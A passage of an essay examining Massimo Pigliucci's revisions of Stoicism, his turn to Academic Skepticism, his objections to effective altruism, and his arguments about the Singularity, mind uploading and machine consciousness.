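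A more important criticism is that people who concentrate on what is up to them may put up with injustice, as the journalist Tim Brinkhof argues in *Forget Stoicism. Skepticism is the ancient philosophy we need today*. Pigliucci holds, in Figs in Winter's *In the media*, that the dichotomy directs people's energy to steps they can take, for instance on climate change. That fits the example of the archer, who still takes the shot. But a large group can often change what one person can't, and people may have to try before they know what is up to them.

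### Stoicism without providence

*A Field Guide to a Happy Life* rewrites the *Enchiridion* section by section. Of its 53 units, 27 depart from Epictetus, and Pigliucci calls the result Stoicism 2.0. He had precedents in the Christian monks who adapted the *Enchiridion* for their own training at least four times, and in Seneca, who called earlier Stoics guides rather than masters.

Some of Pigliucci's changes to Stoicism are easy to accept. He drops the Stoics' belief in divination and the Roman Stoics' rule that sex is only for having children within marriage. He lets people enjoy their possessions as long as they don't become dependent on them. He also wants Stoics to think about the justice of whole societies, because he thinks the ancient Stoics considered only the justice of individuals.

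His largest change is to remove divine providence. The ancient Stoics believed the universe is a living, rational being that orders events for the best. On that view, a death in the family is part of a good plan, so Epictetus could ask people to embrace it. Friedrich Nietzsche later called this attitude *amor fati*, love of fate. Pigliucci sees no evidence of a plan. The Stoics inferred one from the apparent design of nature, and he thinks David Hume and Charles Darwin refuted that inference. He therefore asks people to accept and endure a loss but not to embrace it.

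Traditional Stoics, the modern followers who keep the ancient theology, object that Stoic ethics depends on it. The founders told people to live according to nature because they thought nature was rational and good. If nature is the product of blind causes, following it needs some other justification, and Stoics lose one of their main reasons for not counting a child's death as a misfortune. Reviewers of *How to Be a Stoic* made related complaints. According to The Nation's *Can Stoicism Make Us Happy?*, Pigliucci "runs into trouble" when he replaces Zeus with "Einstein's God", the system of natural causes and effects. Philosophy Now's *How To Be A Stoic by Massimo Pigliucci* cites the classicist A. A. Long's view that separating Stoic ethics from Stoic cosmology and logic seriously distorts what the founders believed. The reviewer also considers it inconsistent to pick and choose among Stoic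 doctrines while treating the ancient Stoics as authorities.

Pigliucci replies by citing Marcus Aurelius, who considered both a providential universe and one made only of atoms and thought people should live the same way in either. On this reading, the only important thing ethics loses is *amor fati*. Pigliucci then reinterprets "living according to nature" as both following the facts that science establishes and using reason to extend the cooperative tendencies humans have as social primates.

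Long's point is about history, and Pigliucci does not claim to preserve the founders' system. But he concedes more in his reply than he admits, because calm in the face of loss is much of what draws people to Epictetus. The new foundation also has a gap, since humans inherited aggression as well as cooperation and biology does not determine which to extend. Pigliucci had made much the same argument against Sam Harris. Yet in a 2026 interview, Brittany Polat's *Cicero, Skepticism, and Stoicism*, he compared ethics to medicine, saying that some conduct is objectively good or bad for humans just as some foods are. Harris had also compared ethics to medicine, and both comparisons assume that flourishing is the goal.

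### Neoskepticism

In 2021 Pigliucci announced that he was moving from plain Stoicism to "a new synthesis" of Skeptic and Stoic ideas, which he called Neoskepticism. He drew on Academic Skepticism, the school that ran Plato's Academy from about 266 to 90 BCE and is distinct from the modern scientific skepticism movement. He made this case that year in a talk to an online conference of Stoics, published as *Stoics vs Skeptics*.

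Pigliucci objected to the Stoic theory of knowledge. Zeno used to explain the theory with his hands. An open palm stood for perception, half-closed fingers for assent and a fist for comprehension. Then he gripped the fist with his other hand and said that this was knowledge, which only a sage, a perfectly wise person, has. The Stoics held that comprehension comes from an impression so clear that nobody can deny it, as a person standing in daylight cannot believe that it is night. The Skeptics answered that someone who is dreaming or hallucinating can feel just as sure. The Stoics replied that such impressions are never truly undeniable, and that a sage could always tell the difference. But Seneca thought sages were as rare as the phoenix, so almost nobody could use this test.

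Because the Stoics thought that virtue is a kind of knowledge, the theory also implied that only the sage is virtuous and everyone else is equally vicious. Pigliucci admits that he used to make convoluted arguments to defend this. He now agrees with the Academic Skeptics that both knowledge and virtue come in degrees.

He ends the talk with a story about the Stoic Sphaerus. King Ptolemy of Egypt offered him a plate of pomegranates, and Sphaerus picked one up to eat and found it was made of wax. When the king said that Sphaerus had assented to something false, he answered that he had assented only to the claim that there were good grounds for thinking they were pomegranates. Pigliucci notes that this answer concedes the argument to the Skeptics.

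Pigliucci took Cicero as his model. Cicero based *On Duties* on a Stoic treatise and tried to live by Stoic ideals, but Pigliucci overstated the case when he told Polat that Cicero "agreed wholesale with Stoic ethics". Cicero attacks Stoic ethics in his own voice in the fourth book of *On Ends*. When his daughter Tullia died, he was overcome by grief, and he recovered by writing himself a letter of consolation. Later that year he wrote, much as a Stoic would, that grief is an unhealthy passion. Pigliucci finds Cicero easier to identify with than Epictetus because Cicero struggled to live up to such ideals.

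Cicero also wrote *On Divination*, which Pigliucci considers the first treatise on pseudoscience. The Stoics reasoned that because everything has a cause, one part of the universe can be a sign of another. Cicero saw that this fails when two events, such as the flight of birds and the result of a battle, have no causal connection. In *Neoskepticism and Moral Education* (2023), Pigliucci argues that the Academics pursued ethics and the study of nature together. He thinks that people who do not understand how the world works take refuge in comforting fantasies, and that moral education should guard against this.

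### Acting without certainty

The Stoics asked how a person who suspends judgment can decide to do anything. The Pyrrhonists, a rival school of Skeptics who suspended judgment for peace of mind, acted on their feelings and senses, the teaching of skilled people, and local custom. Pigliucci objects that someone who simply follows custom has no grounds for opposing slavery. The Academics acted on what seemed most plausible, and their most influential member, Carneades, graded impressions by how well they had stood up to checking. In a 2026 column, *Cicero & the Value of Skepticism*, Pigliucci added everyday examples and rough probabilities to this grading.

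| Grade of impression | Example | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently true | A glance suggests that the coffee mug is half full | Just over 50% |
| Convincingly true | Someone seems to call your name in a noisy station | 60–80% |
| Undiverted (nothing else conflicts with it) | The row and seat match your boarding pass, and nobody objects | About 90% |
| Thoroughly explored | A doctor has run tests, ruled out other illnesses and asked a colleague | About 95% or more |

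Pigliucci compares moving between the grades to Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60 per cent chance of having an infection. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of people with the infection and 10 per cent of those without it. Among 100 such patients, 54 of the 60 infected would test positive, and so would 4 of the 40 others. A positive result therefore raises the probability to 54 out of 58, or about 93 per cent. A negative result lowers it to 6 out of 42, or about 14 per cent. The doctor can begin treatment after a positive result without being certain.

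The numbers are a modern addition, and Pigliucci acknowledges that a mathematical theory of probability came only in the seventeenth century. Carneades's word, *pithanon*, means "persuasive", and a persuasive claim can be false. Cicero translated it with the Latin word from which "probability" comes. *Cicero's academic skepticism* (2006), in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this coinage both important and problematic.

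Scholars disagree about whether Cicero suspended judgment. The speaker in *Commitment without Conviction*, a 2022 talk at NTU in Singapore, held that he suspended judgment about everything. *Doubt and dogmatism in Cicero's Academica* argues that he never did. Pigliucci's Cicero, who holds beliefs but is ready to revise them, is closer to the second reading. He also resembles Cicero's teacher Philo of Larissa, who probably allowed for ordinary knowledge that could turn out to be wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philo of Larissa*. Pigliucci told Five Books (2016) that he is not a scholar of ancient philosophy. His method could be useful even if he has misread Cicero.

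The method is limited, however, because plausibility alone does not settle what to do. A parent who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a child has swallowed poison should call for help at once. Pigliucci advises people to inquire further when more is at stake, but the parent has no time for that and has to decide based on how bad the outcome would be. Doubt also weakens the Stoic ethics that he wants to keep. Someone who is only 80 per cent confident that virtue is the sole good has a reason to treat health and family as possible goods too, a position closer to Aristotle's than to Epictetus's.

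Pigliucci's recent books draw on schools besides Stoicism. *Beyond Stoicism* (2025), written with Gregory Lopez and Meredith Alexander Kunz, includes Epicureans and Skeptics among its guides. *How to Be a (Happy) Skeptic* (2026) interweaves Cicero's life with his philosophy and ends with ten lessons. Pigliucci told Polat that the first thing to do is to ask why we think something is true and how likely we are to be wrong. He told Brinkhof that Skeptics can admit mistakes without shame because their identity does not depend on holding any particular view. Pigliucci has not forgotten Stoicism, despite the advice to do so in Brinkhof's headline. His newsletter still describes the philosophy of life in the book as "rooted in Stoic virtue".

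### Utilitarianism and effective altruism

Pigliucci's commitment to virtue ethics also explains his doubts about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find ways of doing the most good. He discussed it with the writer Michael Shermer in June 2026, in *Massimo Pigliucci on Doubt, Moral Courage, and Living Without Illusions*. His fullest statement is *Some thoughts on Effective Altruism*, an essay in the newsletter Figs in Winter. He agrees that donors should check whether a charity is effective. But he regards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, as part of the movement's foundation, and he rejects it.

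One of his arguments uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". A million people with excellent lives, at 100 units of well-being each, have a total of 100 million units. A billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of a billion. Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being must therefore prefer the second. Pigliucci presents this as a consequence of utilitarianism, but in a note he accepts the philosopher Richard Chappell's correction that it applies to totalism, the view that ranks populations this way. A utilitarian who ranks them by average well-being can avoid it.

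Pigliucci also disputes the philosopher Peter Singer's claim that a distant stranger's child matters morally as much as a neighbor's. He argues that morality grew out of instincts for cooperation in a social species, so people can have special duties to those whose happiness depends on them most directly. This argument is weak by his own standards, because the origin of morality does not determine how far it should extend. The argument also fits awkwardly with Stoicism, which regards all humans as fellow citizens. He answers that the world community is always in the background, and that Marcus Aurelius recognised duties both to Rome and to the universe. But in 2020 he had explained that, for Epictetus, the role of human being outranks every other.

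He is more persuasive when he argues that a single measure of value leaves things out. In 2015 the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of effective altruism, said that he would save a Picasso from a burning building before a child, in order to sell it for charity. Pigliucci replies that art is one of the things that make a life worth saving. He also doubts that anyone can measure the benefits of complex or very long-term projects, and he complains that the movement relies on billionaires without addressing the causes of poverty. In a comment on the essay, a reader who gives a tenth of their income to charity replied that donors can also campaign for higher taxes on the rich.

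Most of these objections challenge utilitarian theory or the movement's politics without undermining its basic advice to donors. A virtue ethicist can explain why a good person is generous, but a generous person with $100 and two charities to choose from still has to find out which one does more good.

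## The Singularity, mind uploading and machine consciousness

Before he wrote about effective altruism, Pigliucci argued for several years with transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Many of them expect a Singularity, a period of runaway technological change often tied to machines that design more intelligent machines. Some also hope for mind uploading, which means transferring a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Pigliucci is sceptical of uploading largely because he doubts substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

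### The conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2010 Pigliucci discussed the Singularity with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, on Bloggingheads, a website for filmed conversations. Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Volunteers later transcribed the discussion, according to MIRI's *New Transcript*.

Yudkowsky began with three definitions of the Singularity. An essay on the institute's website, MIRI (2007), also distinguishes three schools of thought. People who believe in accelerating change expect technology to keep speeding up along a fairly predictable curve. Those who speak of an event horizon think nobody can predict what will happen once there are minds smarter than ours. The third school's idea, an intelligence explosion, goes back to the mathematician I.J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine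 smarter than any human could design a still smarter one, which could then do the same.

The conversation mixed the question of whether a computer could be intelligent with the question of whether an intelligent computer would be conscious, meaning that it would have experiences such as pain or the sight of red. Yudkowsky held that a machine that can solve problems in a wide enough range of subjects is intelligent by definition. Pigliucci thought it might only be simulating intelligence, and he soon turned to consciousness. Human intelligence comes with consciousness, nobody knows how the brain produces it, and he doubted that a computer would have it.

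Pigliucci's main argument was an analogy with photosynthesis, in which plants use sunlight to make sugar. Biologists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate it on a computer, but "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar", he said in a passage quoted by the pseudonymous blogger Disagreeable Me. Photosynthesis needs particular chemicals as well as the right logical structure, and Pigliucci suspected that consciousness does too.

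A reader of Pigliucci's blog who usually agreed with him complained that he had won the debate only rhetorically and had been "stubbornly conflating" intelligence with consciousness. Pigliucci joked that at least he had won rhetorically, and denied that his argument was incoherent. But the complaint is fair, because a Singularity requires machines that can do certain things, above all design better machines, whether or not they feel anything. Disagreeable Me thought Pigliucci was agnostic about whether a computer could behave like a human brain. If one could, it could also do AI research, and doubts about its consciousness would not prevent a Singularity.

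### Is consciousness like sugar or like arithmetic?

The photosynthesis analogy works better when applied only to consciousness. Everyone in the dispute agrees that some simulations have what matters about the original and others lack it.

| What the computer simulates | What it produces | Is it the real thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | A description of sugar | No |
| A rainstorm | A description of rain | No, because nothing gets wet |
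| A pocket calculator | Correct sums | Yes |
| A human brain | Behaviour like a person's, if the simulation is good enough | Disputed |

The blogger Disagreeable Me compares the brain to a calculator. On this view, the brain produces information, which stays the same in any format, just as a novel is the same in paperback or as an audiobook. A computer that simulates a calculation is doing the calculation. Pigliucci objected that brains also produce chemicals. Disagreeable Me replied that an electronic brain could replace whatever those chemicals do for information processing.

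This reply assumes that consciousness is a kind of information processing, which is what Pigliucci doubts. When a reader asked for a defence of that assumption, Disagreeable Me gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can in principle simulate a brain, because the brain is a physical object and the laws of physics are probably computable.
2. The simulation would behave just as the brain does.
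3. If information processing could do the brain's work without consciousness, evolution had no need to produce consciousness.
4. But people are conscious, so consciousness probably can't be separated from the processing.

Another reader pointed out that evolution also produces side effects. A clever brain might be easier to build out of living cells if it is conscious, even though an unconscious clever machine is possible. Disagreeable Me found this implausible but agreed that the argument was not conclusive. The analogy is also inconclusive, because it shows that consciousness could depend on its material but gives no evidence that it does.

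### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In April 2011 Pigliucci criticised Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity and an inventor whose companies had produced a text-recognition system and a music synthesizer. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (2011), he called Kurzweil a crank, in line with his wider work on pseudoscience.

Kurzweil's main evidence is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He thinks that evolution speeds up exponentially, that technology continues the evolution of life, and that the Singularity will arrive around 2045. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, so something that doubles every ten years grows about a thousandfold in a century.

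Pigliucci replied that technological and biological evolution have little in common besides the word "evolution". People design technology, whereas natural selection has no designer, and he knew of no scientifically sensible way in which biological evolution had been accelerating. He also doubted that anyone could measure technological change as a whole, since the speed of microprocessors, which engineers can plot, is only one part of technology. He added that there have already been several Singularities by Kurzweil's definition, which requires only that technology transform human life rapidly and irreversibly.

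Pigliucci's best objection was that Kurzweil's charts used an arbitrary selection of events. They place the formation of the Milky Way, the first flowering plants, rock art and other events on a single line leading to the present. Because people remember more recent events than ancient ones, an author may list a few milestones from the first ten billion years and many from the last ten thousand. The chart will then seem to show acceleration whether or not there was any.

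Pigliucci also held Kurzweil's record of predictions against him. In 2005 Kurzweil had predicted that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings and write images directly onto people's retinas. Pigliucci also saw religious overtones in Kurzweil's promise that people would live as long as they wanted, and in the last of his six epochs of history, in which the universe "wakes up".

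Pigliucci ended with what he thought might be a "knock down argument", modelled on the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about aliens. If intelligent life is common in the galaxy, Fermi asked, where is everybody? Pigliucci's version can be set out in four steps:

1. If Singularities are as likely as Kurzweil thinks, one should already have happened somewhere else.
2. Kurzweil expects the intelligence it produces to spread through the universe.
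3. Nobody has seen any sign of this.
4. Singularities are therefore much less likely than Kurzweil thinks.

Pigliucci called this argument the "Pigliucci paradox", but it is no stronger than Fermi's question, which he described as serious but not decisive. There may be no other technological civilisations to have had a Singularity. One may also have happened too far away for its effects to have reached Earth, since, as Pigliucci himself insists, nothing travels faster than light. And the argument counts only against a Singularity that spreads across the universe, whereas machines could transform life on Earth without leaving it.

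### The intelligence explosion

Several readers thought Pigliucci had picked too easy a target. The first comment under the post linked to MIRI's list of three schools, and another reader said he had argued only against "the silliest person in the room". They wanted him to answer the argument for an intelligence explosion, which starts from the claim that people will one day build a machine better than themselves at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

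Pigliucci replied that Kurzweil was by far the most visible advocate, and that he didn't see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change. He was right that an explosion would involve acceleration, but in Good's argument the acceleration results from building the machine, whereas Kurzweil starts from a supposed law of history. So someone can reject all of Kurzweil's charts and still accept Good's argument.

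A better objection would question how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. If every later machine also improves by 10 per cent, the eighth new machine scores more than 200, and the scores keep rising without limit. But if each gain is half the previous one, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, never reaching 120. Good's argument requires some reason to expect the first pattern, but Pigliucci did not press this objection.

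In the same discussion he said he had never claimed that mind uploading "cannot be done in principle". He thought transhumanists had not done the work in philosophy and cognitive science needed even to begin to show that it was possible. He was also suspicious of substrate independence, which he compared to the idea of silicon-based life. Silicon forms a much narrower range of compounds than carbon, so silicon-based life may be possible, but that is far from obvious.

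### Would an upload be conscious?

Pigliucci made his fullest argument in reply to David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind who takes both the Singularity and uploading seriously. Their chapters appeared in the 2014 book *Intelligence Unbound*.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) defends functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. He asks readers to imagine that tiny machines replace a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. The person would behave as before and report no change. Consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that replacing one neuron, or a small part of one, would switch it off. If it faded, the person might, for example, lose colour vision while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He concludes that consciousness would most probably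 remain, and that a good enough computer copy of the whole brain would also be conscious.

Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, disagreed. The legal scholar John Danaher set out both sides in numbered premises in two articles for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In Danaher's version, Pigliucci's first argument runs:

1. An upload can be conscious only if the computational theory of mind, which says that mental processes are computations, is correct.
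2. That theory is probably wrong.
3. Conscious uploads are therefore probably impossible.

Pigliucci gave two reasons for the second premise. One came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a founder of the computational theory, who later argued that the theory covers only specialised "modular" processes. Pigliucci counted consciousness among the "global" processes that it leaves out. Danaher called this little more than an appeal to authority, because Pigliucci did not explain Fodor's reasoning or mention that the psychologist Steven Pinker had replied to it. The complaint is fair, because although Fodor's change of mind is a reason to look at his argument, readers need to see the argument to judge whether he was right.

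The other reason concerned the Church–Turing thesis. Alan Turing described an idealised computer that follows simple rules one step at a time. According to the thesis, this computer can do any calculation that a person could do by following rules mechanically. Some philosophers have taken this to show that a computer could do whatever a brain does. Pigliucci cited the philosopher Jack Copeland, who points out that the thesis does not cover what every possible machine could do. Copeland is right, but his point only removes one bad argument for the computational theory. To refute the theory, someone would have to show that the brain does something no computer could, and nobody has found a mathematically uncomputable problem that people can solve.

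Danaher thought that Pigliucci was on firmer ground when he attacked functionalism:

1. A conscious upload is possible only if we know how to build a functional copy of a brain.
2. We don't know what that would take.
3. A conscious upload is therefore not possible.

In this form the conclusion is too strong. Nobody in 1900 knew how to build an artificial heart, but that did not make one impossible. The argument does show that nobody is yet justified in assuming that uploading would work, which is closer to what Pigliucci said in 2011. Besides drawing the photosynthesis analogy, he argued that neurons have to grow, form connections, and release and respond to chemicals, and that only some materials would allow this. He wrote that whether silicon neurons could work as well as living ones was "an exclusively empirical question".

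Danaher accepted this point because nobody knows which details of the brain a copy has to reproduce. Chalmers also admits that he assumes such a copy is possible. But Pigliucci's wording brings him close to functionalism. If the question is whether silicon neurons can function as well as carbon ones, then a silicon brain whose neurons did so should be conscious.

Pigliucci also accused believers in uploading of dualism, the view that the mind is something separate from the body. In *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a summary and critique of the chapter, the blogger SelfAwarePatterns replied that the only dualism required is the ordinary distinction between software and hardware. The blogger's position is more convincing, because a functionalist can hold that every mind needs some physical system to run on, even if several kinds would do. Chalmers is a dualist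 of a sort, because he thinks experience is something over and above the physical facts, but the neuron argument doesn't depend on that.

### The hard problem

Chalmers is best known for naming the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why experience accompanies brain processes at all. Among other examples, he uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who lives in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour but not what it is like to see red.

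Pigliucci does not think there is a separate hard problem of consciousness. In a 2013 article in *Philosophy Now*, "What Hard Problem?", he argued that the idea rests on a category mistake. In his view, scientists may one day explain how and why people see red, and their explanation would not be flawed just because reading it doesn't make anyone see red.

That means he can't rely on an argument Danaher offered in his support. Danaher argued that engineers can make an artificial heart because they can observe from the outside everything a heart has to do, but they can't observe consciousness this way. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could confirm that an upload was conscious, but it relies on the kind of gap between observation and experience that Pigliucci plays down. He has to treat machine consciousness as an ordinary question for biologists, so he should explain what evidence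 would answer it.

### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. If a machine scanned a man's brain and started a copy on a computer without harming him, most people would say that he was still himself and the upload was a copy. Pigliucci asked why killing the man should turn the copy into him. He concluded that an upload that destroys the brain is suicide, or murder if someone else does it. For the same reason, he thought it obvious that Captain Kirk dies every time he uses the transporter in *Star Trek*.

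Chalmers had already given this argument in his own chapter, with a biological "BioDave" and a digital "DigiDave", along with a counterargument. In the counterargument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work the same way. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, yet after 100 months his whole brain is artificial. If he survives that, he should also survive a replacement that takes hours or minutes, and it is hard to say why an instant one would be different.

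Danaher criticised Pigliucci for repeating Chalmers's first argument and ignoring the gradual case, and sided with Chalmers. That seems right, although the gradual argument has a weakness. Small steps can add up to a large change, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Perhaps Dave survives less and less as the months pass. Chalmers considers this possibility but finds it hard to accept, partly because the brain's matter also changes in ordinary life.

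A commenter on the SelfAwarePatterns post offered a way to resist the argument about copies, comparing uploading to a river that divides, where neither branch is the original and both continue it. On this view, a person who makes a copy has two futures, and destroying the brain at the moment of copying leaves one. This avoids Pigliucci's conclusion, but it may not comfort the man in the chair whose brain is to be destroyed.

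Philosophers are divided on the closely related question of whether a person would survive teleportation into new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. He is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading but would hesitate before trying it.

### After 2014

Pigliucci returned to these subjects in interviews with Nikola Danaylov, who runs Singularity Weblog and sometimes writes as "Socrates". *Prof. Massimo Pigliucci* (Socrates, 2020) covers consciousness, uploading and Kurzweil's six epochs. *Massimo Pigliucci on Story, Virtue, Character and AI* (Danaylov, 2022) discusses, among other topics, transhumanism and AI as technocratic attempts to engineer away humanity's flaws.

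A brief search of Pigliucci's newsletter, Figs in Winter, and of interviews from 2023 to 2026 found no statement by him on language models, AI risk or whether current AI systems are conscious. The newsletter's *Suggested Readings* section has linked to a profile of a philosopher who studies potentially conscious AI and, in another issue, to an article arguing that even the smartest AI probably won't be alive, but these links don't show what Pigliucci himself thinks.

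By December 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on what found it, so the suggestion that computers merely simulate intelligence is now much weaker. Machines that help to build their successors also make Good's argument harder to dismiss, though they don't fix the flaws in Kurzweil's charts. These achievements don't settle Pigliucci's claim about consciousness, because they show what the systems can do, not whether they feel anything. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Scientific American that intelligence and consciousness are separable, so one can exist without the other.

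The neuroscientist Anil Seth has defended a view similar to Pigliucci's. In "The Mythology of Conscious AI", which won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize in English, he disputes the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. Gardels (2026) sums up the position in the title *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*.

Others think the question is still open. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls the direct question currently intractable because scientists have no generally accepted theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that defenders of biological views often don't make clear which property of living things computers lack, or why it matters. Pigliucci named some candidates in 2014, such as neurons' ability to grow and respond to chemicals. But he showed only that neurons need these abilities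 to work in a brain, not that every conscious system must have them.
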